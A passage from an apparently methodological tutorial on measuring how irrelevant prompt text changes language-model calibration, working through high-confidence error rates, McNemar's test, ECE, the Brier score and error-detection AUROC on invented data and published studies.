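| Right | Right | 730 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong (induced error) | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right (repaired) | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 15 |

The six-point drop in accuracy is the net result of 90 induced errors and 30 repairs. A filter with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would miss two-thirds of the induced errors, because 60 of them have a confidence of 0.95. Some induced errors would also appear in a second clean run, and a comparison with the noise floor shows roughly how many.

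The 15 new high-confidence errors in the last row are old mistakes that now have higher confidence, so a study that counts only induced errors would miss them.

Adding the context also removes 5 high-confidence errors, because the model now answers correctly or is less confident. The other 25 appear in both conditions. If the model could also refuse, a refusal might eliminate a high-confidence error too, and those cases would be better listed separately.

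### Testing whether the rise is more than chance

To test the rise, the experimenter sorts the same 1,000 questions again, this time by whether each answer was a high-confidence error.

| | Distractor: high-confidence error | Distractor: anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: high-confidence error | 25 | 5 |
| Clean: anything else | 75 | 895 |

*McNemar's test*, the standard test for paired yes/no outcomes, uses only the 80 questions that changed. If irrelevant text had no effect, a high-confidence error would be as likely to vanish as to appear, so the 80 changes should split about 40 to 40, like coin tosses. With $b$ new ones and $c$ that vanished, the test statistic is

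$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(75 - 5)^2}{80} = 61.25$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact probability that 80 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 75 to 5 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The test excludes the other 920 questions because their outcomes are the same in both conditions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which used the test to compare prompts for writing code, also reports the ratio $b/c$. Here the ratio is 15, so high-confidence errors appeared 15 times as often as they disappeared.

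When there are few changes, the formula is only approximate, so the exact test is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, of which a new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. The formula gives a p-value of 0.020, and the exact test gives 0.039. A common correction, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring, which gives 0.046 here.

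The totals in the two conditions aren't enough to calculate the result of the test. For example, Model A's high-confidence errors fall from 30 to 24. If 6 vanished and no new ones appeared, the exact p-value would be 0.03. If 16 vanished and 10 appeared, it would be 0.33. Readers can't tell which happened if a study publishes only the totals.

McNemar's test also detects only a net change, so new high-confidence errors can offset those that disappear, just as gains and losses can cancel in accuracy. If the added context caused forty new high-confidence errors and removed forty others, the test statistic would be zero.

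The size of the rise matters more than the p-value. It is $(b - c)/N$, or 7.0 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

$$\frac{b - c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{N}}$$

The square root is $\sqrt{80 - 4.9} \approx 8.67$, so the interval runs from 5.3 to 8.7 points. Treating the two conditions as separate sets of questions would give 4.9 to 9.1, and an unpaired experiment would need about 1.6 times as many questions to match the paired one's precision. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a larger benefit from pairing when measuring accuracy. Across 40 comparisons between models on public benchmarks, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

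Small rises take a lot of questions to detect because high-confidence errors are rare. Kotawala gives the number needed for an 80% chance of a significant result as

$$N^* = \frac{7.85\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the per-question differences. For a rise like model B's, this comes to about 120 questions. Suppose instead that new high-confidence errors appeared on 3% of questions and old ones vanished on 2%, a net rise of one point. The experiment would then need about 3,900 questions. Many benchmarks are much smaller than that, so a study that finds no significant rise may simply have been too small.

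If the model answers each question 20 times per condition, each question has a rate of high-confidence errors instead of a yes or no, so McNemar's test doesn't apply. The experimenter can then average the per-question differences between conditions and calculate the confidence interval from how much they vary. McNemar's test also doesn't apply to the share of confident answers that are wrong or the share of errors that are confident, because their denominators differ between conditions. A paired bootstrap like Setiawan's works for both, since it recomputes each rate every time it redraws the questions.

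Answers to questions that share a subject or an irrelevant passage may also change together, so the data provide less information than the same number of independent questions would. The bootstrap should then resample whole groups of questions. When Kotawala accounted for subject groups in one large benchmark, the number of pairs of neighbouring leaderboard ranks that the data could not separate rose from 4 of 9 to 6 of 9.

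### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) published the closest procedure in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They looked for wrong answers that models give with high certainty to questions the models can demonstrably answer. To find such questions, they had each model answer trivia and search questions six times and kept only the questions it got right every time. They then put a harmless preamble in front of these questions and looked for new errors.

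In one preamble, a child asks for help with a school project. Adding it changed Mistral-7B-Instruct's answer for the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* from Scholastic to J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99. It also changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer for the gas that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off from hydrogen chloride, which is correct, to hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98.

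Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by how much sampled answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to choose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. With the natural proportions, errors would have been too rare to influence the choice much, so the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as certain. Even with the stricter threshold, 10% to 40% of the errors counted as certain.

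That figure is a share of errors, not of questions. *HACK*, a follow-up by the same group (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), gives enough detail to roughly estimate the share of questions. Models answered between 3% and 14% of the known questions wrongly, depending on the model, the questions and the preamble. For Mistral-7B on search questions with realistic preambles, the share was about 9%, and about 40% of such errors were above the probability threshold. Roughly 4% of the known questions therefore became high-confidence errors.

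The thresholds were often well below 0.9. For the basic version of Mistral-7B on trivia questions, the threshold was 0.5, and about 20% of the errors had a higher probability. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, so the problem was worse there. The method also fits the threshold to answers given after the preamble. It therefore measures how much the certainty of right and wrong answers overlaps in that condition, but not whether the preamble made errors more confident.

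Some of the errors may come from regression to the mean, because the design keeps only questions that the model had just answered correctly. Others may come from having fewer worked examples, since the prompts for the first step contained three and the prompts with preambles contained only one.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether high certainty on wrong answers could be due to chance. They compared the high-certainty errors after the child's preamble with those after another preamble, about two students called Alice and Bob. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of errors on both lists by the number on at least one. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, with certainty measured by probability, the overlap was 28%. Two lists of 100 errors would have that overlap if they shared about 44. When the researchers drew random sets of the same size from all the errors 10,000 times, the average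 overlap was 5%. The real overlap was significantly higher than the random one for every model and certainty measure.

Part of that overlap could arise because the two preambles cause errors on many of the same questions. But the gap remained when the researchers looked only at errors that both preambles had caused, at 52% against 10% for the same model and questions. High-confidence errors therefore do recur on particular questions. However, the least confident errors recurred too. Their overlap in basic Mistral-7B was 23%, against 28% for high-confidence errors. In the instruction-trained version, the figures were 14% and 36%. In the basic model, at least, the test mostly shows that the model's certainty about a given question is fairly stable, and gives little reason to treat high-confidence errors as a separate kind.

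All these models date from 2024 and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The preambles also frame the questions rather than adding random text. The child's request contains no evidence about any answer, but it gives some information about who is asking. The Alice and Bob preamble is harder to call irrelevant, because it describes Bob, who will be answering, as the less clever of the two and needing only to pass. This gives a model playing Bob some reason to answer badly, which a page of made-up words would not.

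## Measuring the shift in calibration error

The rate of high-confidence errors depends on a threshold and ignores every answer below it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, uses all the answers. To compute it, an experimenter sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those distances, giving larger groups more weight:

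$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{conf}_m$ and $\text{acc}_m$ are the group's mean confidence and accuracy.

The answers in the invented data set form three groups, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40. In the clean condition, exactly 95%, 70% and 40% of the answers in these groups are right, so ECE is 0. ECE is also 0 for model A in the distractor condition. Model A makes 60 more errors there, but it gives fewer answers at 0.95 and more at 0.40, and the accuracy of each group still matches its confidence.

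For model B, the irrelevant text raises ECE to 0.0945:

| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Distance | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 650 | 0.846 | 0.104 | 0.0675 |
| 0.70 | 270 | 0.630 | 0.070 | 0.0190 |
| 0.40 | 80 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.0080 |

Model B is overconfident in the top two groups and underconfident in the last, but ECE adds all three distances regardless of direction. The *confidence gap*, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, keeps the direction. Model B's mean confidence rises from 0.820 to 0.8385 while its accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.76, so its gap rises from 0 to 0.0785. Subtracting the last group's contribution to ECE instead of adding it gives the same figure (0.0675 + 0.0190 − 0.0080 = 0.0785).

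The change in the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy. For model B, the gap grew by 0.0785, of which 0.0185 came from higher confidence and 0.06 from lower accuracy.

### Why ECE rises when accuracy falls

ECE can never be smaller than the size of the confidence gap. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for ECE that makes this easy to prove. Write $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Multiplying each group's distance by the group's size turns the averages into sums:

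$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\sum_{i \in m}(c_i - y_i)\right|$$

The confidence gap is the same double sum without the absolute values. Since the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values,

$$\text{ECE} \;\geq\; \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)\right| = \left|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\right|$$

The two sides are equal when no two groups have errors in opposite directions. The inequality holds however the experimenter groups the answers.

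Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) prove the same inequality in a different form in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. They use the average confidence in wrong answers, $o$, and the average doubt (1 minus confidence) about right answers, $u$. The confidence gap equals $o$ times the share of wrong answers minus $u$ times the share of right answers. For model B in the distractor condition, $o$ is 0.754 and $u$ is 0.135, so the gap is 0.181 − 0.1025 = 0.0785.

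If a model is perfectly calibrated in the clean condition, its mean confidence equals its accuracy and its ECE is zero. If irrelevant text then lowers its accuracy by six points while its mean confidence stays the same, the gap between the two becomes 0.06, and ECE rises to at least 0.06.

Suppose a third invented model, C, has the same clean results as A and B and reports the same confidence on every question in both conditions. With irrelevant text in the prompt, it correctly answers 530 of the 600 questions where it reports 0.95 confidence, 195 of the 300 at 0.70, and 35 of the 100 at 0.40. Its accuracy is 76% and its ECE is 0.06. A study could describe this rise in ECE as "irrelevant text makes the model overconfident", since confidence now exceeds accuracy, but readers could wrongly take that to mean that the model's confidence went up.

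For a user, model C is still much worse with the irrelevant text, since it makes 70 errors at 0.95 confidence instead of 30. But the fault is that its confidence didn't fall when its accuracy did. Comparing mean confidence on the same questions in the two conditions shows whether confidence rose. Readers need the change in accuracy to interpret any published change in ECE, including those in *NOVA*.

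Average confidence in wrong answers can be misleading in the same way. For model C, it rises from 0.64 to 0.69 even though no answer's confidence has changed, because some answers with 0.95 confidence that used to be right are now wrong.

### When losing accuracy makes ECE look better

The rule that ECE must rise assumes the model is well calibrated at the start. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and gets 80% right. It is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. If irrelevant text lowers its accuracy to 72% and leaves its confidence unchanged, ECE falls to 0.02, and the text appears to have improved calibration. The confidence gap went from −0.10 to −0.02 only because accuracy fell towards the model's confidence.

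Kim and Kang found a real case of this effect when they marked the same answers, with the same confidence scores, by a stricter rule that required an exact match with an accepted answer. Accuracy fell by 0.106 on average across 15 combinations of model and question set. Token scores computed after the bare question had been below accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations, so the drop generally brought accuracy closer to them. Stated confidence had been above accuracy in all 15, so the drop widened the gap. The difference between the two methods' ECEs shifted in favour of the token score in every combination, by 0.181 on average.

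ECE can also stay almost the same while a model goes from overconfident to underconfident. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to pick one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a message. They repeated the training with some correct labels replaced by random wrong ones, and tested each version on 1,065 correctly labelled items.

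| Share of labels replaced | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 7.0% | +6.6 |
| 10% | 86.7% | 6.4% | −4.6 |
| 20% | 83.5% | 13.1% | −12.3 |
| 40% | 78.1% | 24.4% | −24.3 |

With 10% of the labels replaced, mean confidence dropped by about 11 points, from 93.5% to 82.1%, while accuracy and ECE barely moved. ECE ended up close to where it started because the model went from overconfident to underconfident by a similar amount, so a report with only accuracy and ECE would miss the change. Each row with replaced labels comes from a single training run, and the study changed the training data rather than the prompt, but adding irrelevant text to a prompt could also shift confidence without much change in ECE.

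ECE and the gap together show how much of the error lies in each direction. *V-ECE* (2026) splits calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. With ordinary groups, the gap is the first part minus the second, so

$$\text{over} = \frac{\text{ECE} + \text{gap}}{2}, \qquad \text{under} = \frac{\text{ECE} - \text{gap}}{2}$$

In Khan and Misri's study, replacing 10% of the labels reduced the overconfident part of the calibration error from 6.8 points to 0.9 and raised the underconfident part from 0.2 to 5.5. For model B in the distractor condition, the overconfident part is 0.0865 and the underconfident part is 0.008. The overconfident part is the more relevant one to measure, because irrelevant text that produces confidently wrong answers should increase it.

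### Distractors that are answer options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on 4,326 short factual questions, asking each question once alone and once with "distractors". With distractors, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 73.4%, and its ECE fell by 92%, from 0.450 to 0.037. This fall could easily be mistaken for evidence that distractors improve calibration.

These distractors were three plausible wrong answers, which the models saw in a shuffled list with the right answer. That changes the task from recalling a fact to choosing among four options, where random guessing would score about 25%. Because the list includes the right answer, it is not irrelevant context, so the study gives no evidence about how irrelevant text affects calibration.

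Chhikara attributes the better calibration to the constraint that answer options provide, but higher accuracy may explain most of it. If an overconfident model becomes more accurate and its confidence stays the same, its ECE falls by about as much as its accuracy rises. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 38 points and its ECE fell by 41. In all six models the two changes were within six points of each other, as one would expect if the models' confidence had stayed about the same.

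GPT-4o also answered 137 questions correctly without the options but wrongly with them. Its confidence on those questions would be interesting, but the ECE combines them with 1,569 that changed from wrong to right.

### Choosing the groups

When scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the experimenter has to group them into bins, usually 10 or 15 of equal width. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose the bin from 0.90 to 1.00 contains 100 answers with confidence 0.91, all of them right, and 100 with confidence 0.99, of which 90 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence and accuracy differ by 0.09 in each set of answers.

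This is a particular danger for language models because their scores cluster near the top of the scale. If irrelevant text raised a score from 0.91 to 0.99, the change would fall within one bin. More bins would help, but each would contain fewer answers, so its accuracy estimate would be noisier.

ECE can also jump when confidence scores move slightly across a bin edge. If 100 answers all have a confidence of 0.50 and half of them are right, ECE is 0. If the right answers then rise to 0.501 and the wrong ones fall to 0.499, a bin edge at 0.50 puts them in separate bins, with accuracies of 100% and 0%, and ECE rises to 0.499. Irrelevant text could cause shifts this small without any practical effect on users.

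*Equal-count bins* avoid some of the trouble by putting the same number of answers in each bin, so the bins are narrow where scores are dense. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found them consistently more accurate than equal-width bins in simulations based on image classifiers. For a paired experiment, it makes sense to set one shared set of bin edges using the answers from both conditions, so that a given confidence always falls in the same bin.

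Equal-count bins work badly when many answers have the same score. With ten bins of 100, model B's 650 answers at 0.95 would fill six and a half bins, and the bin each answer landed in would depend on the order of the file. If a model uses only a few values, each value can be its own group, as in the invented data, with rare values merged into a neighbouring group.

*Smoothed ECE* does away with bins. In the version by Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, each answer's difference between correctness and confidence is spread over nearby confidence levels by a bell-shaped weight $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, and the measure adds up the size of what remains:

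$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

An answer whose confidence moves from 0.499 to 0.501 now changes the result only slightly. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method searches for the smoothing width that equals the resulting error, so it smooths more when calibration is worse. The review also warns that another measure with the same name uses a fixed width of 0.01, so a report should identify the version. Smoothed ECE still doesn't show whether the error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. Because the weights for each answer add up to 1, it cannot be smaller than the size of the confidence gap.

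The choice between these methods may matter less than the literature on their flaws suggests. When Kim and Kang replaced ten equal-width bins with three alternatives, including a smoothed one, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token scores changed by an average of 0.027 or less. Changing the text before the answer changed it by 0.287. Using from 5 to 50 bins did not alter how often that text determined which score looked better. But if adding irrelevant text shifts ECE by only a few hundredths, the choice of method could produce or hide that shift.

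### Why small samples inflate ECE

Model A's ECE of exactly 0 is artificial. In a real sample, a well-calibrated model would by chance get slightly more or fewer than 95% of its 0.95-confidence answers right, and either deviation adds to ECE. If the three clean groups had true accuracies of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, the average ECE would be about 0.0145 with 1,000 questions and about 0.046 with 100. The confidence gap has no such bias because deviations above and below cancel on average.

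Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. With 200 answers and equal-width bins, a measured ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence scores were distributed. Even with 5,000 answers, the measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated model could be off by about two points. In another simulation, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. They squared the distances before averaging, so these figures are only a rough guide for ordinary ECE.

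Subtracting one ECE from another does not reliably cancel the upward bias, because Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias is largest for well-calibrated models. If model B's true accuracies were those in its table, chance would add about 0.0145 to its ECE in the clean condition and almost nothing in the distractor condition. The measured rise would then average about 0.08 instead of 0.0945, so the usual experiment would understate the harm. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) argues that a different bias, which can make ECE underestimate the true error, should matter little to a study of differences, but the upward bias can distort those differences.

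*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) shows that the inflation also shrinks as the number of answers grows. If irrelevant text made a well-calibrated model refuse 600 of 1,000 questions, the expected ECE would rise from 0.0145 for all 1,000 answers to about 0.023 for the remaining 400, assuming the same mix of confidence levels. Comparing only the questions answered in both conditions makes the two samples equal in size, but the result then applies only to those questions.

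Some estimators subtract an estimate of the bias. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) studies one for squared calibration error, where the bias of the ordinary estimate grows with the ratio of bins to answers. With the correction, the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues instead propose using the largest number of equal-count bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. In their simulations, subtracting the bias worked better for perfectly calibrated models, and their method worked better for realistic, miscalibrated ones. The better estimator may therefore differ between conditions, since the model may be well calibrated in the clean condition and poorly calibrated in the distractor condition. An experimenter should use the same estimator for both conditions and check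 that the other gives a similar change.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence has a Brier score of 0.9025, compared with 0.16 at 0.40 confidence, so confident errors weigh heavily. The score needs no bins, and because it is an average over questions, the difference between conditions has none of ECE's upward bias.

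| | Clean, A and B | Distractor, A | Distractor, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap | 0 | 0 | +0.0785 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.0945 |
| Brier score | 0.1155 | 0.1380 | 0.1767 |

The Brier score gets worse for model A even though its calibration is still perfect, because the score measures more than calibration. When every answer in a group has the same confidence, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 + \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\text{acc}_m(1 - \text{acc}_m)$$

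The first part is the squared version of calibration error. The second is small when each group is almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, so it depends on accuracy and on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For model B in the distractor condition, the first part accounts for only 0.009 of the total 0.177. The Brier score is therefore a useful check on overall damage, but a poor substitute for ECE and the gap for measuring calibration.

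### Testing the change

The standard way to compute a confidence interval for a change in ECE is a paired bootstrap like the one for error rates. For each resample, the program regroups the answers, computes ECE for each condition and takes the difference. Kim and Kang used 10,000 such resamples for their comparisons.

Resampling adds to ECE's existing upward bias. The invented clean data have an ECE of 0, but almost every resample will have a higher one, with an average of about 0.0145. For model B, the resampled rises in ECE would centre on about 0.08, below the 0.0945 in the data, so the interval would be too low.

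The confidence gap does not have this problem. Even if the experimenter treated the two conditions as separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the rise in model B's gap would run from about 0.045 to 0.112. Pairing the questions would normally narrow the interval, because a question that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other.

For ECE itself, a swap test avoids the bias. For each question, the program swaps the clean and distractor results with probability one half. It then recomputes the change in ECE, and repeats both steps 10,000 times. If the irrelevant text had no effect, the swapped results would be as likely as the original ones, so the p-value is the share of repeats with a change at least as large as the observed one. After swapping, both conditions contain the same mix of clean and distractor results on average, so their biases cancel.

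A significant result shows that ECE changed, but the cause could be lower accuracy with no change in confidence, as in model C. To check for this, the experimenter can run the same test on mean confidence alone, which would show no change for model C and a rise of 0.0185 for model B.

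## Measuring how well confidence still separates right from wrong answers

A confidence threshold helps only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and ECE does not measure that. *Error-detection AUROC* does. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above each threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, and the area under it equals this probability.)

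To compute it, pair every right answer with every wrong one and count:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the right answer higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In the clean condition of the invented data set, pairing each of the 820 right answers with each of the 180 wrong ones makes 147,600 pairs. The 570 right answers at 0.95 confidence rank above the 150 wrong answers at 0.70 or 0.40 in 85,500 pairs, and the 210 right answers at 0.70 rank above the 60 wrong answers at 0.40 in another 12,600. The two answers tie in 38,400 pairs.

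| | All pairs | Right answer higher | Tied | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, A and B | 147,600 | 98,100 | 38,400 | 0.795 |
| Distractor, A | 182,400 | 125,376 | 42,048 | 0.803 |
| Distractor, B | 182,400 | 83,800 | 73,600 | 0.661 |

The irrelevant text lowers both models' accuracy by six points. Model A's confidence then separates its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than before, while model B's does so much worse.

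### Why AUROC and ECE can move separately

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that any change that preserves the order of the probabilities leaves AUROC the same. Suppose irrelevant text adds 0.04 to every score in the clean data and changes no answers. The scores become 0.99, 0.74 and 0.44, AUROC stays at 0.795, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.04. If the text instead raised the scores by unequal amounts, to 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80, AUROC would still be 0.795, but ECE would be 0.124 and the number of errors at or above 0.9 would rise from 30 to 120. Scores cannot exceed 1, however, so a large enough shift pushes different scores onto the same value and creates ties, which can change AUROC.

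AUROC can also fall to 0.5 while ECE stays at 0. This would happen if irrelevant text led the model to give every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, like score A in the opening example of four answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing which answers to release.

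*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) shows that AUROC and ECE can change differently in a real model. Its small model picks from a list of options and can run the same layers up to eight times before it answers. Between the first pass and the eighth, mean confidence rose by 0.100, to 0.869, on right answers and by 0.093, to 0.660, on wrong ones. Because these gains were similar, AUROC improved only from 0.760 to 0.795. ECE fell from 0.105 to 0.082 by the third pass, while accuracy was still climbing quickly, then rose to 0.093 as confidence kept growing without much gain in accuracy. After the eighth pass, 19.7% of the errors had a confidence of at least 0.9. This experiment varied the number of passes, not irrelevant text, but if irrelevant text raised confidence on right and wrong answers alike, AUROC would not show the increase.

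### Two conditions, two sets of errors

AUROC also does not depend on how many errors there are. If the distractor condition had twice as many errors, but the spread of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers stayed the same, AUROC would not change. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) defends the measure partly because this property allows comparisons between data sets in which an outcome is more common in one than in the other. That looks ideal for studying irrelevant text, which usually changes the number of errors.

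However, the model's confidence in its new errors may be quite different from its confidence in the old ones. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) concluded that error-detection AUROCs cannot be compared directly between image classifiers. Each classifier makes its own mistakes, so each AUROC describes a different sorting problem, and some of these problems are easier than others. Their argument applies equally to one model in two conditions. Model B, for example, gets 90 questions wrong that it used to get right, and gets 30 right that it used to get wrong.

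Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method that makes a classifier less accurate may also raise its AUROC, by adding errors that are easy to detect. This happens with Model A, where the number of wrong answers at 0.40 confidence doubles from 60 to 120. These easy cases raise AUROC from 0.795 to 0.803, so someone who looked only at AUROC would think the irrelevant text had improved the model.

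I would not throw the comparison out, though.

Each AUROC correctly measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers in its own condition, which is what an operator has to rely on. The difference between the two AUROCs doesn't show whether it comes from a change in the model's confidence or in its errors.

### Separating old errors from new ones

AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, which makes it easy to split. For each wrong answer $j$, let $r_j$ be the share of right answers with higher confidence, counting ties as half. With $n_W$ wrong answers,

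$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_W}\sum_{j=1}^{n_W} r_j$$

In model B's distractor condition, $r_j$ is 0.362 for a wrong answer at 0.95 confidence, 0.836 at 0.70 and 0.974 at 0.40. Averaging $r_j$ over any group of errors gives that group's AUROC against the same 760 right answers. In the four-way table of paired outcomes, 90 of model B's 240 errors were induced and the other 150 were also wrong in the clean condition.

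| Errors | At 0.95 | At 0.70 | At 0.40 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 induced | 60 | 25 | 5 | 0.527 |
| 150 older | 40 | 75 | 35 | 0.741 |
| All 240 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.661 |

The last figure is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of errors: (90 × 0.527 + 150 × 0.741) / 240 = 0.661. Model B's confidence still separates the older errors from right answers fairly well, but barely separates the new ones.

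Comparing 0.741 with the clean figure of 0.795 is still not quite fair, because the clean figure includes 30 wrong answers that became right once the context was added, and the two figures also use different sets of right answers. A strict comparison uses only the 880 questions with the same outcome in both conditions, 730 right and 150 wrong. Suppose the numbers of these answers given at confidence 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 are as follows.

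| | 730 right in both | 150 wrong in both | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 525 / 175 / 30 | 28 / 78 / 44 | 0.791 |
| Distractor | 540 / 155 / 35 | 40 / 75 / 35 | 0.749 |

The sorting problem is now identical in both rows, so Ashukha and colleagues' objection no longer applies. The drop of about 0.04 must come from changes in confidence. The full drop was 0.134, so most of it comes from the change in which answers are wrong. The strict comparison leaves out the induced errors, so it can't replace the split by type of error.

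The figure for induced errors also needs a baseline, because some right answers turn wrong in a second clean run, and the model may assign those errors equally high confidence. If the new errors in that run also had an AUROC near 0.53, the irrelevant text would be producing more of an ordinary kind of error. If their AUROC were 0.70, the text would be producing errors that are unusually hard to detect.

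### Ties

About 26% of the pairs are tied in the clean condition, and 40% are tied in model B's distractor condition. Ties can lower AUROC by themselves. If irrelevant text made the model state 0.95 wherever it would have stated 0.70 and changed nothing else, AUROC would fall from 0.795 to 0.642, a bigger drop than model B's.

That drop would be a loss for anyone who relies on the stated number. But the model might only be rounding more, so the drop would not prove that it had less information about which answers were wrong. A finer score, such as the average of all possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, can help distinguish these two explanations.

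Small models often give the same confidence to a large share of their answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but 87% to 97% of the answers had confidence at the ceiling, so the ranking depended on the other 3% to 13%. With 500 questions, that could be as few as 15 answers. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) describes a model that used at most six different confidence values and had an average AUROC of 0.501.

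AUROC can also understate the harm from ties, which can leave an operator with few, widely spaced thresholds for rejecting answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compared two confidence scores from Qwen3-32B. The model's stated confidence took at most 12 different values on any data set, while a score based on the probabilities of the possible ratings took at least 630. The finer score raised AUROC by only 0.9 percentage points. But in one case, reaching 98% accuracy meant rejecting 39.7% of the answers with the stated confidence and only 28.1% with the finer score.

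A study should therefore report the share of tied pairs in each condition next to the AUROC.

### Testing the drop when errors are few

The paired bootstrap used for error rates also gives an interval for the drop in AUROC. Chance does not inflate AUROC the way it inflates ECE, so the resampled differences centre on roughly the right value. To get an interval for the induced errors alone, the program also keeps each question's "old" or "new" label.

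For model B, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about 0.08 to 0.18 even if the experimenter treated the two conditions as separate sets of questions. With 100 questions in the same proportions, it would run from about −0.02 to 0.29, so the experiment could not show that AUROC had fallen. The AUROC of 0.527 for the 90 induced errors has an interval of about 0.48 to 0.58, so the true value could easily be 0.5.

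The precision of an AUROC estimate usually depends more on the number of errors than on the number of questions. Julka scored answers by how much five samples differed, and computed AUROC on several question sets. On 238 general-knowledge questions with 94 errors, AUROC was 0.64, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.70. On 219 clinical questions with only 11 errors, it was 0.63, but the interval of 0.39 to 0.86 is compatible with anything from worse than guessing to very good.

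Julka also warns against relying on an AUROC from fewer than about fifty usable answers. The warning is about a score that measures how well a retrieved network of facts supports the answer, and that is often undefined. Fifty is a sensible minimum for other scores too, but it isn't enough, because the clinical set has well over fifty answers and only 11 errors. AUROC is undefined when every answer is right or every answer is wrong, as in one group of 58 questions that Julka's system got entirely wrong. It will also be undefined in about 5% of bootstrap resamples of a condition with only three errors, because those resamples will contain no errors.

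### The error rate at a fixed share of answers

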